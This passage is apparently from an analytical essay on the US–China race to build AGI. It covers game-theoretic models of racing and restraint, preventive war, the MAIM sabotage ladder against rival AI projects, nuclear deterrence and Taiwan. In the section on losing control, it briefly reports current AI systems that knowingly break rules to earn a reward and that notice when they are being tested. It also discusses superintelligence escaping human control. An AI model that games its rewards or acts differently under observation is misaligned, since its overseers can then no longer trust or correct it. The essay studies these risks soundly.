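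A worse catastrophe widens the region. Doubling D to 20 raises the upper boundary to about 7.8 but leaves the lower one at 2.1. A planner who cared equally about both states would count the catastrophe twice, once for each state, and with D at 10 would wait until V reached 6.25. This calculation still omits the losses of every other country.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive as long as its enemy refrains too, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive it is to strike first. Holding back from building AGI does not protect a country from a rival's misaligned AGI.

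The region exists only if D > IS / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π)), a condition Kapelko (2026) derives in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. In this example, D must exceed about 1.7. (Tan prints a different condition, which does not follow from the two thresholds.) Better safety also shrinks the region, which runs only from about 1.9 to 2.8 if π rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

### What if neither side deploys?

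Tan compares leading with following but gives no payoff for the case where neither state deploys. If both states get zero in that case, and each has an even chance of being first when both try to deploy, the example produces four different games.

| Value of AGI | Best choice if the rival waits | Best choice if the rival deploys | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.1 | Wait | Wait | No reason to race |
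| 2.1 to 4.7 | Wait | Deploy | Trust dilemma |
| 4.7 to 6.25 | Deploy | Deploy | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Above 6.25 | Deploy | Deploy | A race that pays on average |

The whole suicide region is a trust dilemma. States in it race because they expect their rival to, and they would stop if they were confident that the rival would too. The forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reaches the same conclusion with a simpler model. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes stable once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 10 per cent. Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

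Restraint becomes more fragile as AGI becomes more valuable, even before a state would gain by cheating. When the value of AGI, V, is 3, a state does better to wait unless it thinks its rival is at least 83 per cent likely to deploy. At V = 4.5, that threshold falls to 17 per cent.

Tan answers that the race has already begun, so each side should assume that the other will accelerate. Tan could defend this assumption better by considering timing. Suppose both states expect to wait until V reaches 5, when the leader would gain 0.2 and the follower would lose 1.2. Each would rather deploy at 4.9 than let the other go first. Knowing this, the other plans to deploy at 4.8, and the planned date keeps getting earlier until V is about 2.1, where going first brings no advantage. Restraint is therefore hard to maintain if both sides expect it to end. An agreement would have to remain credible even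 after deploying alone had become advantageous.

Including the missing option, mutual restraint, also changes what a smaller disaster might achieve. Tan predicts that such a "warning shot" would not slow the race, because D does not affect the choice between leading and following, but D does affect the choice between deploying and mutual restraint. At V = 6, a state that thinks D is 10 gains by deploying alone. If a disaster persuaded both governments that D was really 20, deploying alone would mean an expected loss of 1.16, and mutual restraint would become stable. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, considers global cooperation on AI safety unlikely before major incidents occur. In Tan's model, cooperation would remain unlikely afterwards, but it becomes more plausible if mutual restraint is an option.

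### What if the sides disagree about the danger?

Suppose each government thinks its own AGI would be safe with a probability of 0.8, but its rival's with a probability of only 0.7. Following now looks much worse, and leading is better at any positive V. The risk of catastrophe no longer cancels out when a government compares leading with following. It becomes a reason to hurry, because each government wants to protect the world from an AGI it considers less safe than its own. Tan calls this incentive the saviour premium and finds the same reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The developers who worry most about catastrophe may therefore be in the greatest hurry.

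Disagreement about how safe AGI is can be just as harmful, because one confident government is enough to start the race. Suppose one government believes that AGI is 95 per cent safe whoever builds it, while the other believes it is 80 per cent safe. The optimist gains by deploying once V exceeds about 2. At V = 3, it would deploy even if it knew that its rival would wait, and the pessimist, knowing this, would rather deploy first.

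In September 2026 the American government was more confident than the Chinese one, at least in public. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts President Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping, who had mentioned the danger of losing control of AI in a recent speech. However, public speeches are weak evidence of what a government would do.

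### What if losing is not so bad?

A larger share for the loser makes leading less urgent. In the example, the suicide region disappears when S reaches 0.4, because leading is then better than following only above 6.25, the same point at which leading starts to bring a net gain. Rivals could in theory agree by treaty to give the loser such a share. But a winner with overwhelming power might break the treaty, and 40 per cent is a lot to give away.

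Governments also fear being dominated, which is worse than having a small market share. In Tan's model, a follower gets zero at worst when a rival's AGI succeeds. If the follower also lost just 1, leading would start to beat following at a V of about 0.4 instead of 2.1. Tan's other remedy is a penalty for the leader alone, such as a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys AGI without a safety certificate. This would work on companies, but, as Kapelko objects, no world government exists to impose it on superpowers.

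### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers the United States would face in a race: being overtaken, triggering a war and losing control of AI.

At most one country can win the race, and it might not be the United States. But a country that doesn't race is easier to overtake, so the danger of being overtaken is a reason not to race only if Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not yet racing and that an American race could prompt it to start.

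AI is hard to count, so two governments may disagree about who is stronger and both enter a war expecting to win. One of them might not know that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its systems. A weaker state that was losing ground might automate its decision to launch nuclear weapons; the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A state that feared falling behind for good might even start a preventive war.

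The suicide-region model leaves out war. The worst a rival can do in it, apart from causing a catastrophe that hits everyone, is win the race. Adding war to the model would deter a state from racing if doing so might provoke an attack, but it could encourage a state to race if it feared that looking weak would invite one.

The danger of losing control is new. Rendall and colleagues argue that AGI is quicker to build if its makers ignore safety, so a race favours whoever cares least about safety. A race also takes time and researchers away from safety work, encourages secrecy and makes joint research between the superpowers harder. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They also quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of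 losing control (the worked example uses 20 per cent) rather than fall behind.

It is unclear how likely this outcome is. Rendall and colleagues point to current AI systems that knowingly break rules to earn a reward and others that notice when people are testing them. This shows that developers do not fully control what they have built, but not that a superintelligence would escape their control. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar concluded in a review that year that it is hard to be extremely confident either that such AI threatens humanity's survival or that it doesn't.

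### The case for racing

Some people favour racing because they take these dangers seriously. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a country well ahead of its rivals could use some of that time for safety work, whereas a country in a close race could not. In his view, the United States could then use its strong position to set up international safety rules.

Tan's model partly supports this. A leader that knows its rival can't deploy for a long time can wait until AGI is safe enough to be worth deploying. But the lead has to be long. Suppose five years of safety research have brought π to 0.8. On Tan's formula, another four months, about as long as OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek in reasoning models, would raise it only to 0.82. Reaching 0.9 would take more than two years. Aschenbrenner would object that advanced AI could itself do the safety research, so a few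 months of research might achieve far more than it does today. That is possible, but it requires relying on AI systems before anyone has shown that they are safe.

Rendall and colleagues find other gaps in the plan. It assumes that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that the United States could then intimidate China, or disarm it and overthrow its government, without unacceptable losses. It also assumes that the American government would use its lead to work on safety. And if superintelligence could support a lasting dictatorship in China, as Aschenbrenner feared, it could also support one in the United States.

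In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Aschenbrenner argues that a government that understood the dangers of AGI would also understand its power, and would fear that being months behind could mean staying behind forever. He thinks any treaty would be unstable because a country that cheated could quickly gain a decisive lead. The essay also quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who notes that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them. If building AGI is the same as using it, a country that waits would be unable to retaliate.

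Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, adds that inspectors could hardly verify a ban, because developers can hide or falsify software and training data. If that is right, the trust dilemma is little better than a Prisoner's Dilemma in practice. Restraint would be stable if each side could be confident that the other was also holding back, but neither can have that confidence without verification.

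Ferguson makes the most concrete case for competing in ordinary military AI. Ferguson argues that only AI can coordinate a defence against 10,000 drones at once, and that the United States is far behind in drone production. Ukraine expects to build ten million drones in 2026, and Ferguson puts China's likely output at 8 to 15 million. The Pentagon planned for 300,000 by 2027. China's figure covers all its manufacturers, so it is a better guide to industrial capacity than to the size of its drone force.

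The suicide-region model is a poor guide to competition in autonomous weapons, although Tan suggests that it applies there too. A drone that fails usually harms its owner or the people near it, not both superpowers equally. When D is zero, the suicide region disappears, and buying drones to match a rival's can be a sensible investment unless the drones make a catastrophic war more likely.

A few scholars see benefits in speed. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster AGI development could strengthen strategic stability. Rendall and colleagues cite her among writers who suggest that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone to the errors and emotions that distort human decisions in a crisis. These benefits would come only once AGI existed and people trusted it, so they do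 little to reduce the dangers of the race to build it.

American officials tend to make a simpler argument, that the United States must stay ahead of China. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Trump rejected this the next day, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He said the United States was ahead of China and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins", and that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable but also thought it important to stay ahead. Quaggin's *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026) reports that Representative Brian Mast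 and Senator Jim Banks had voiced concern in June that China was eroding the American lead.

If Trump is right that the catastrophe won't happen, racing makes sense in every model here as long as the prize is large enough. So he and Amodei disagree mostly about how large the danger is. Trump also said that winning would help deal with the risks. Like Aschenbrenner's plan, this works only if the winner still controls its AI and has time to make it safe.

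Beijing may not see much difference between the two American camps. In Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, Chinese experts said both camps wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. The article described Amodei's appeal as an attempt to protect the American lead. If Chinese leaders share that view, an American offer to slow down would do little to convince them that the United States would actually do so.

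## When a state might attack or sabotage a rival's AI programme

A government that is losing an AI race can try to stop the leader by corrupting its training runs, cutting the power to its data centres or bombing them. Such an attack is preventive if the attacker wants to keep a rival from becoming stronger later, and pre-emptive if the attacker thinks the rival is about to strike. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the Perry World House collection, considers preventive attack the route to war most relevant to the AGI race.

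### Why a declining state may prefer war now

War destroys things that both sides value, so two sensible governments should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. If one state has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the other could hand over roughly 80 per cent of what they are disputing, and both would avoid the war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why such deals can fail. One reason is the commitment problem, which arises when a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself to today's terms. Once it is stronger it will ask for more, and no court or police force can stop it.

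In Fearon's model, two states dispute something worth 1 in every period (a year, say). In each period the rising state demands a share, and the declining state accepts or fights. The winner of a war keeps everything from then on. The result depends on four numbers:

- **p₁** is the rising state's chance of winning a war now.
- **p₂** is its chance of winning from the next period onwards.
- **δ** is the weight both states give to the next period compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, the stake is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in all.
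- **c** is what a war would cost the declining state.

By fighting now, the declining state can expect (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c. If it waits, the best it can hope for is the whole stake in this period. After that, the rising state will leave it just enough to make fighting pointless, which is (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c. The declining state therefore does better to attack now when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose that δ is 0.9 and the two sides are evenly matched today, so p₁ is 0.5. If a war would cost the declining state 10, then under the formula it attacks if it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise above about 67 per cent. If the cost is above 40, it does not attack even if it would be certain to lose later.

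These figures assume that the rising state could later demand more than the original stake, such as tribute or a change of government. In Fearon's own model it can't, which makes war much easier to deter. The worst peace the declining state could face gives it everything in this period and nothing afterwards, worth 1 in total. Fighting now is worth 5 − c, so it attacks only if the war would cost it less than 4. The assumption matters for AI because people who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage think its owner could demand anything.

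Nuclear weapons raise c, the cost of attacking. If everything in dispute is worth 10 and a nuclear war would cost 1,000, a 4 per cent chance of one adds 40 to the expected cost of attacking, and even a 0.4 per cent chance adds 4. But a government that believes its survival is in question may accept risks that it would refuse over a border province. Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and cite American behaviour in the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent.

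The speed of the rise matters as much as its size. If the rival's chance of winning jumps from 50 to 90 per cent in one period, the declining state attacks when war costs it 10, on the looser assumption about demands. If the same rise takes eight periods, at five points each, the declining state never attacks, even if war costs it nothing, because the rising state can offer enough in every period to make waiting worthwhile. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds a common mechanism behind preventive war and pre-emptive attack, and large, rapid shifts in power are central to it. An AI that improved itself very quickly could cause such a shift, while steady progress to the same final level would be much less dangerous.

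Fearon concludes that a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked or think its rival is greedy or deceitful. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this to superintelligence and puts the chance that the first country to have it would gain a decisive advantage above 50 per cent. Nobody could then punish that country for breaking its earlier promises, so its rivals would have little reason to rely on even a sincere promise to share the benefits.

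Some historical evidence supports the theory. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, which made them more willing to risk war. But Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

The nuclear precedents are closer to AI, and more reassuring. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did neither, although both rivals were about to acquire a weapon that would greatly reduce its freedom of action.

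### When both sides expect to win

Fearon's other explanation for war is that governments disagree about who is stronger and have reasons to hide the truth. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two estimates added up to well over 100 per cent. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It couldn't tell Russia this, because Russia would not have believed it, and revealing its plans would have made them less likely to work.

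If each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, their estimates add up to 140 per cent. A division of the stake can then satisfy both only if they expect their combined losses from fighting to equal at least 40 per cent of the stake's value.

AI makes such disagreements more likely because a country's AI capability is hard to measure. Satellites can show roughly how much computing power a country has, but not which programs are running on it or how good they are. Rendall and colleagues add that even developers' own assessments of AI systems are imprecise and often wrong. Like Japan's war plan, a secret way into an enemy's networks has to stay hidden, because an enemy who knew about it could close it.

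Fearon had some doubt about this explanation. If hidden strength often caused wars, leaders should sometimes respond to a rival's firmness by lowering their estimate of their own chances of winning. He knew of no clear case of this happening, and suspected that poor judgement may explain more disagreements about who would win than secret information does. If he is right, better information about a rival's AI would do less to prevent war than one might hope.

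Uncertainty can also discourage attacks. In his 2025 chapter for Perry World House, Fearon points out that a general who suspects hackers are inside his systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation. If both sides have this worry, it could make war slightly less likely. But it would do little to restrain a government that was sure its networks had not been hacked.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

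If a state could stop a rival's AI programme through sabotage instead of full-scale war, c would be low, and preventive action would make sense in many more cases. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this possibility. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI.

They argue that a rival's dash for superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether it succeeds or fails. If the rival keeps control of its AI, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Other states will therefore disable the project before it is finished. Knowing this, no state will start one. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They set out the possible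 attacks as a ladder:

1. **Espionage.** Agents read the developers' messages and break into their phones and offices.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or corrupt insiders steal the model, quietly spoil its training or make chips fail more often.
3. **Overt cyberattack.** The attacker deletes code or disables a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. **Physical attack.** Missiles or other weapons hit data centres or the power stations that feed them.
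5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker strikes many data centres or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Covert sabotage is attractive because training a large model is unpredictable even without interference, so a sabotaged run may look like bad luck. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to make missile strikes unnecessary in most cases.

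They also think defending data centres is impractical. No current system can protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could still get in during construction. They recommend that rivals agree not to fortify their data centres, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also recommend that rivals explain in advance what each rung of the escalation ladder means, and put large data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

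Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney found it unclear whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. A defender of the theory replied under their article that it was both, since states can already cripple one another's largest projects and should try to preserve that ability. Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, treats MAIM as a forecast of what great powers will do.

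### Would the threat work?

Critics answered within weeks. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published a commentary in March 2025, and Wildeford and Delaney built on it in April. They compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which works because everybody can recognise a nuclear attack, see where it came from and expect a devastating reply. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), tested the theory against seven conditions for successful deterrence. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence.)

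#### Unclear red lines

Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress comes in small steps, and a government that tolerates each one may never act. Hendrycks replied to this objection with an example of a red line: thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no people involved. He expects such a project to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it.

Abecassis thinks full automation of AI research is the latest possible place to draw the line. Research is automated gradually, and a model that writes ordinary software well is also useful for building the next model. Rendall and colleagues say early stages of this process are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. A government that waited until a rival no longer needed human researchers might not be able to tell when that happened, and by then it might be too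 late to act.

Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a hidden project without knowing that it exists, yet it needs the threat to win the inspections that would reveal the project. The state could threaten other targets instead, but that would be blackmail on a far larger scale.

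#### Hidden and dispersed computing

Developers may learn to train large models across many ordinary sites, or hide the work underground. They can also rebuild what an attacker destroys or restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that the biggest projects still need vast concentrations of chips, and suggested that states which value stability might agree to keep it that way. That is a fair answer for now, but it makes deterrence depend on a technical fact that could change, or on the kind of agreement that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

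Mueller notes that the American AI sector is large, varied and mostly privately owned, so crippling it by force would take more than a few small strikes. China's programme is more centrally controlled, which may make it easier to find and hit.

#### Retaliation

An attack on a data centre might start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat to sabotage American AI would be a bluff.

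This objection is strongest against missile strikes and weakest against covert sabotage, which the victim may never trace. Tit-for-tat punishment is also a poor deterrent, because a state losing the race would welcome damage to both AI industries. Mueller, citing the RAND commentary, compares this to trading a rook for an opponent's queen. Covert attacks are therefore the hardest to deter, although they are probably also the least effective.

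#### The speed of progress

If AI research sped up tenfold, as Hendrycks and colleagues think possible, a decade of progress would take one year. A four-month lead would then equal more than three years of progress at the old pace. A rival's spies would have to discover the project, persuade their leaders that it was dangerous and mount an attack within a few months. MAIM's defenders use the same arithmetic to explain why states would care about leads that look small today.

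Abecassis's strongest objection is that sabotage may only delay a project. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI, and both carried on more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted development. He admits that this is a small sample, but a state that hopes to dominate the world is unlikely to give up because of a delay.

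Delay may still help the saboteur a great deal. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in the years up to 2025, so an attack that delayed the Americans by six months would have closed the gap. MAIM could therefore fail as deterrence and still describe the powers' behaviour well if they kept racing and sabotaging each other, which is a less comforting future than the stalemate Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

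#### Would governments notice in time?

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply in AI Frontiers, MAIM's defenders rejected the suggestion that powerful states would lack the foresight to act. They expect national security officials to understand the stakes, and they think even a racing state's allies would be gravely concerned, because an AI that escaped control would threaten them too. If so, a government that retaliated for sabotage of its AI project might get little sympathy abroad.

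Rendall and colleagues are less sure that leaders will react. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Such complacency is bad for safety but reduces the danger of preventive war. There is some evidence of it. Abecassis remarked in 2025 that, apart from export controls, nobody had seen states use threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. Secret sabotage could have escaped notice, but a threat can deter only those who know about it.

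### How likely is a preventive attack?

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examined the danger of preventive attack in the race for advanced AI in a 2025 working paper. Rendall and colleagues cite that paper, as well as Wildeford and Delaney, and say it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Bombing a data centre would be an act of war in response to training a computer model, which is normal business today. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

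Mueller cites Burdette and Demelash on a different danger, that a state that already had AGI might strike its competitors to remain the only one with it. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues conclude that AI probably won't cause a major war.

Mueller argues that AI would lead to war only if leaders came to want an attack and deterrence then failed to stop them. It is easy to imagine leaders wanting an attack, but states have wanted many things that they did not fight for. China might not even want to stop American progress. It could let the Americans do the expensive pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. Wrecking American laboratories would defeat that plan.

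Limited attacks are harder to rule out because they appear to require few resources and be easy to deny. A small clash can also grow into a large one. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

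Making data centres resilient is nearly the opposite of what MAIM requires. If data centres can survive an attack, a rival has less reason to try one, but it also loses its means of stopping a dash for superintelligence. Resilience is therefore the better policy only if rash attacks on ordinary AI programmes are a greater danger than the programmes themselves. Backup sites and spare capacity also look alarming when only the leader has them, though they look innocent when both sides do.

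### Would nuclear forces survive?

All these calculations change if AI can take away a country's ability to retaliate. A state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent in a few years would have a strong reason to act while it still had one. Hendrycks and colleagues list three ways AI might do this: sensors that expose missile submarines, systems that find every mobile launcher on land, and missile defences that can stop any missiles that survive a first strike.

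In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) offer a thought experiment about submarines. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, the field would make a century of progress by 2040. The United States plans to build twelve submarines of the new Columbia class. Before the last one was first deployed, the science of finding it would be fifty years beyond what its designers expected at the end of its life. Pruet and colleagues don't predict this, but they point out that navies plan over decades and have no experience of science moving so fast.

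Fearon's 2025 chapter is the fullest argument that nuclear forces would survive an attack. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same moment, using thousands of pieces of equipment in an operation that nobody can rehearse. If a country has 200 hidden warheads and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the attacker destroys all 200 only about 13 per cent of the time. On average two warheads survive, which is enough to destroy two cities.

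The chances might not be independent, because a successful cyberattack on the command system could disable the whole force at once. Fearon answers that countries can cut these systems off from outside networks and rely on printed tables of random codes. The damage would probably also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

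Defenders can also make the search harder. They can build decoys, keep bombers in the air and choose hiding places at random, so that not even a superintelligence can predict them without the right information. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could move to lakes where enemy submarine hunters can't follow, such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a perfect first strike may be beyond any possible computer.

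Missile defence has a similar weakness. Hypersonic missiles and weapons launched into partial orbits can change course unpredictably, and decoys are cheap. A bomb also doesn't have to arrive by missile. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of American missile defences. A desperate state could smuggle small bombs into enemy cities before a war. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

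A stronger economy or army does not let one nuclear state conquer another as long as the other can retaliate. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can neither invade it safely nor make it give up its weapons. Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins. He compares confrontations between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. In terms of his 1995 model, nuclear deterrence limits what a rising state can later demand, which weakens the case for attacking it now.

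The argument applies only to forces that are well hidden and well run, and a small arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets. Countermeasures take time to build, although so do the sensors and missiles that would make them necessary. Some countermeasures, such as bombs hidden in foreign cities or missiles that nobody can recall, are frightening in themselves. Fearon also sets aside the possibility that AI could control the minds of a country's leaders or officers, since almost no defence would work against that. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people may be no better at guessing what a superintelligence could do than gorillas are at guessing how humans might defeat them. Fearon would reply that if we can credit a superintelligence with any power we imagine, no policy can be better than another.

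On present evidence Fearon has the better case, because he names specific obstacles while the other side mostly points to unknown abilities. But leaders may believe otherwise and act on that belief. Fearon thinks that a deliberate first strike would be unlikely even if AI improved its prospects, and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. His 1995 article sets out when that danger arises. Suppose a state has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first and a 40 per cent chance if its enemy does. Peace is then secure only if the two sides expect their combined losses from war to equal at least 30 per cent of the value of what is at stake. The losses from nuclear retaliation would easily meet that condition, unless a government convinces itself that its enemy will not retaliate.

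Nuclear missiles that would survive an attack can deter a rival from using superintelligence to conquer a country, but they cannot stop it from building a superintelligence that nobody can control. A government that feared such a system more than it feared its rival could still have a reason to attack the rival's data centres. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems acting on their own.

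### What Taiwan adds

Taiwan's factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. Their dispute began long before modern AI, but it now affects who can build the most powerful systems. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

Fearon's 1995 article helps explain why compromise would be difficult. States can usually divide what they are arguing about, but some territory is a source of power, and giving it up weakens a state in later negotiations. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it feared Stalin might use them to press for more. The refusal led to a war that both countries had wanted to avoid. If control of Taiwan's chip factories also brought a lead in AI, Washington would have a similar reason to resist even a gradual change in the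 island's status.

Taiwan's chip factories could make war more tempting or less. A war could stop production for everyone, which gives both China and the United States a reason for caution. But the country that gets fewer of the best chips has less to lose. If China were cut off from them and falling behind, it might see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to slow the United States without attacking American territory.

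Military AI might also change each side's chances in a war. Fearon thinks that if China were first to use AI to find and hit targets much faster, it could disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. Those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. Once both sides had such systems, he expects they would favour the defender, because attackers have to move and expose themselves, and an invasion fleet would have to cross the strait.

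A war over Taiwan could lead to attacks on data centres even if AI did not cause the war. Mueller warns that either power might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or force it to back down. The government under attack might not be able to tell whether its enemy was trying to win the war or end the AI race.

Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more of its own advanced chips so that it depends less on Taiwan. This would reduce the damage from a war, but new factories take years to build. Meanwhile, Beijing would know that it was losing its power to hurt American AI by closing the Taiwan Strait. In Fearon's model, this kind of decline makes acting early look attractive.

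## What makes cooperation between rivals possible

Fear of decline can lead a state to attack, but it can also make a state more willing to bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union prepared for nuclear war with each other for decades, yet they signed treaties that capped or abolished some of their weapons. Whether AI rivals can do the same depends on what they want, how quickly each would notice the other cheating, and how much a state must reveal to prove that it is complying.

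### The trust dilemma

The trust dilemma is also called the stag hunt, after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag. Any one of them can leave and catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the others lose the stag. Nobody gains by betraying the rest, but a hunter who expects someone else to leave should go after a hare himself.

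Two states are in this position if each most wants neither to race, rather than to race alone as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the earlier example with a shared danger of 1.5, a state does better to hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

Two governments can end up racing even when both want restraint. Suppose each sees a 40 per cent chance that the other will race. Both will then race, and each will take the other's racing as proof that it was right to worry.

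Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman hold that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. As summarised in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), they argue that a race makes both a great-power war and a loss of control more likely, so mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states. If they are right, diplomacy could help, because evidence that a rival has stopped can give a government a reason to stop too, which it would not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the argument works only if governments see the danger.

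### A moratorium out of self-interest

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence say that it can't work because each country would gain by breaking it. Roussel and colleagues built a game to test this. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or to pause. If the winner has raced, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its superintelligence, which ruins both states. (The figure comes from surveys of AI researchers and is very uncertain.) A state that pauses takes every precaution, which removes the danger but slows it down. Four variables decide the result:

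- **Capability gap (Δ)** is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and wealth. Zero means that the rivals are level.
- **Winner's advantage (W)** is what the loser misses, on a scale from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
- **Cost of uncontrolled AI (C)** compares a loss of control with a safe win. If C is 5, the catastrophe is five times as bad as winning is good.
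- **Technological uncertainty (σ)** is the part that chance plays. When it is small, the stronger side almost always wins.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a rival that pauses is worth as much as 0.15 of extra capability. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state does better to join a rival's pause if

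C > (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))q − 1

and to pause even while its rival races if

C > (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)q − 1

The first row of the table is an even contest with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. Each of the other rows changes one variable.

| Case | Both race | Only the laggard races | Depends on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even contest | C below 1.6 | – | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent (W = 0.7) | C below 0.8 | – | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
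| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C below 0.8 | – | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
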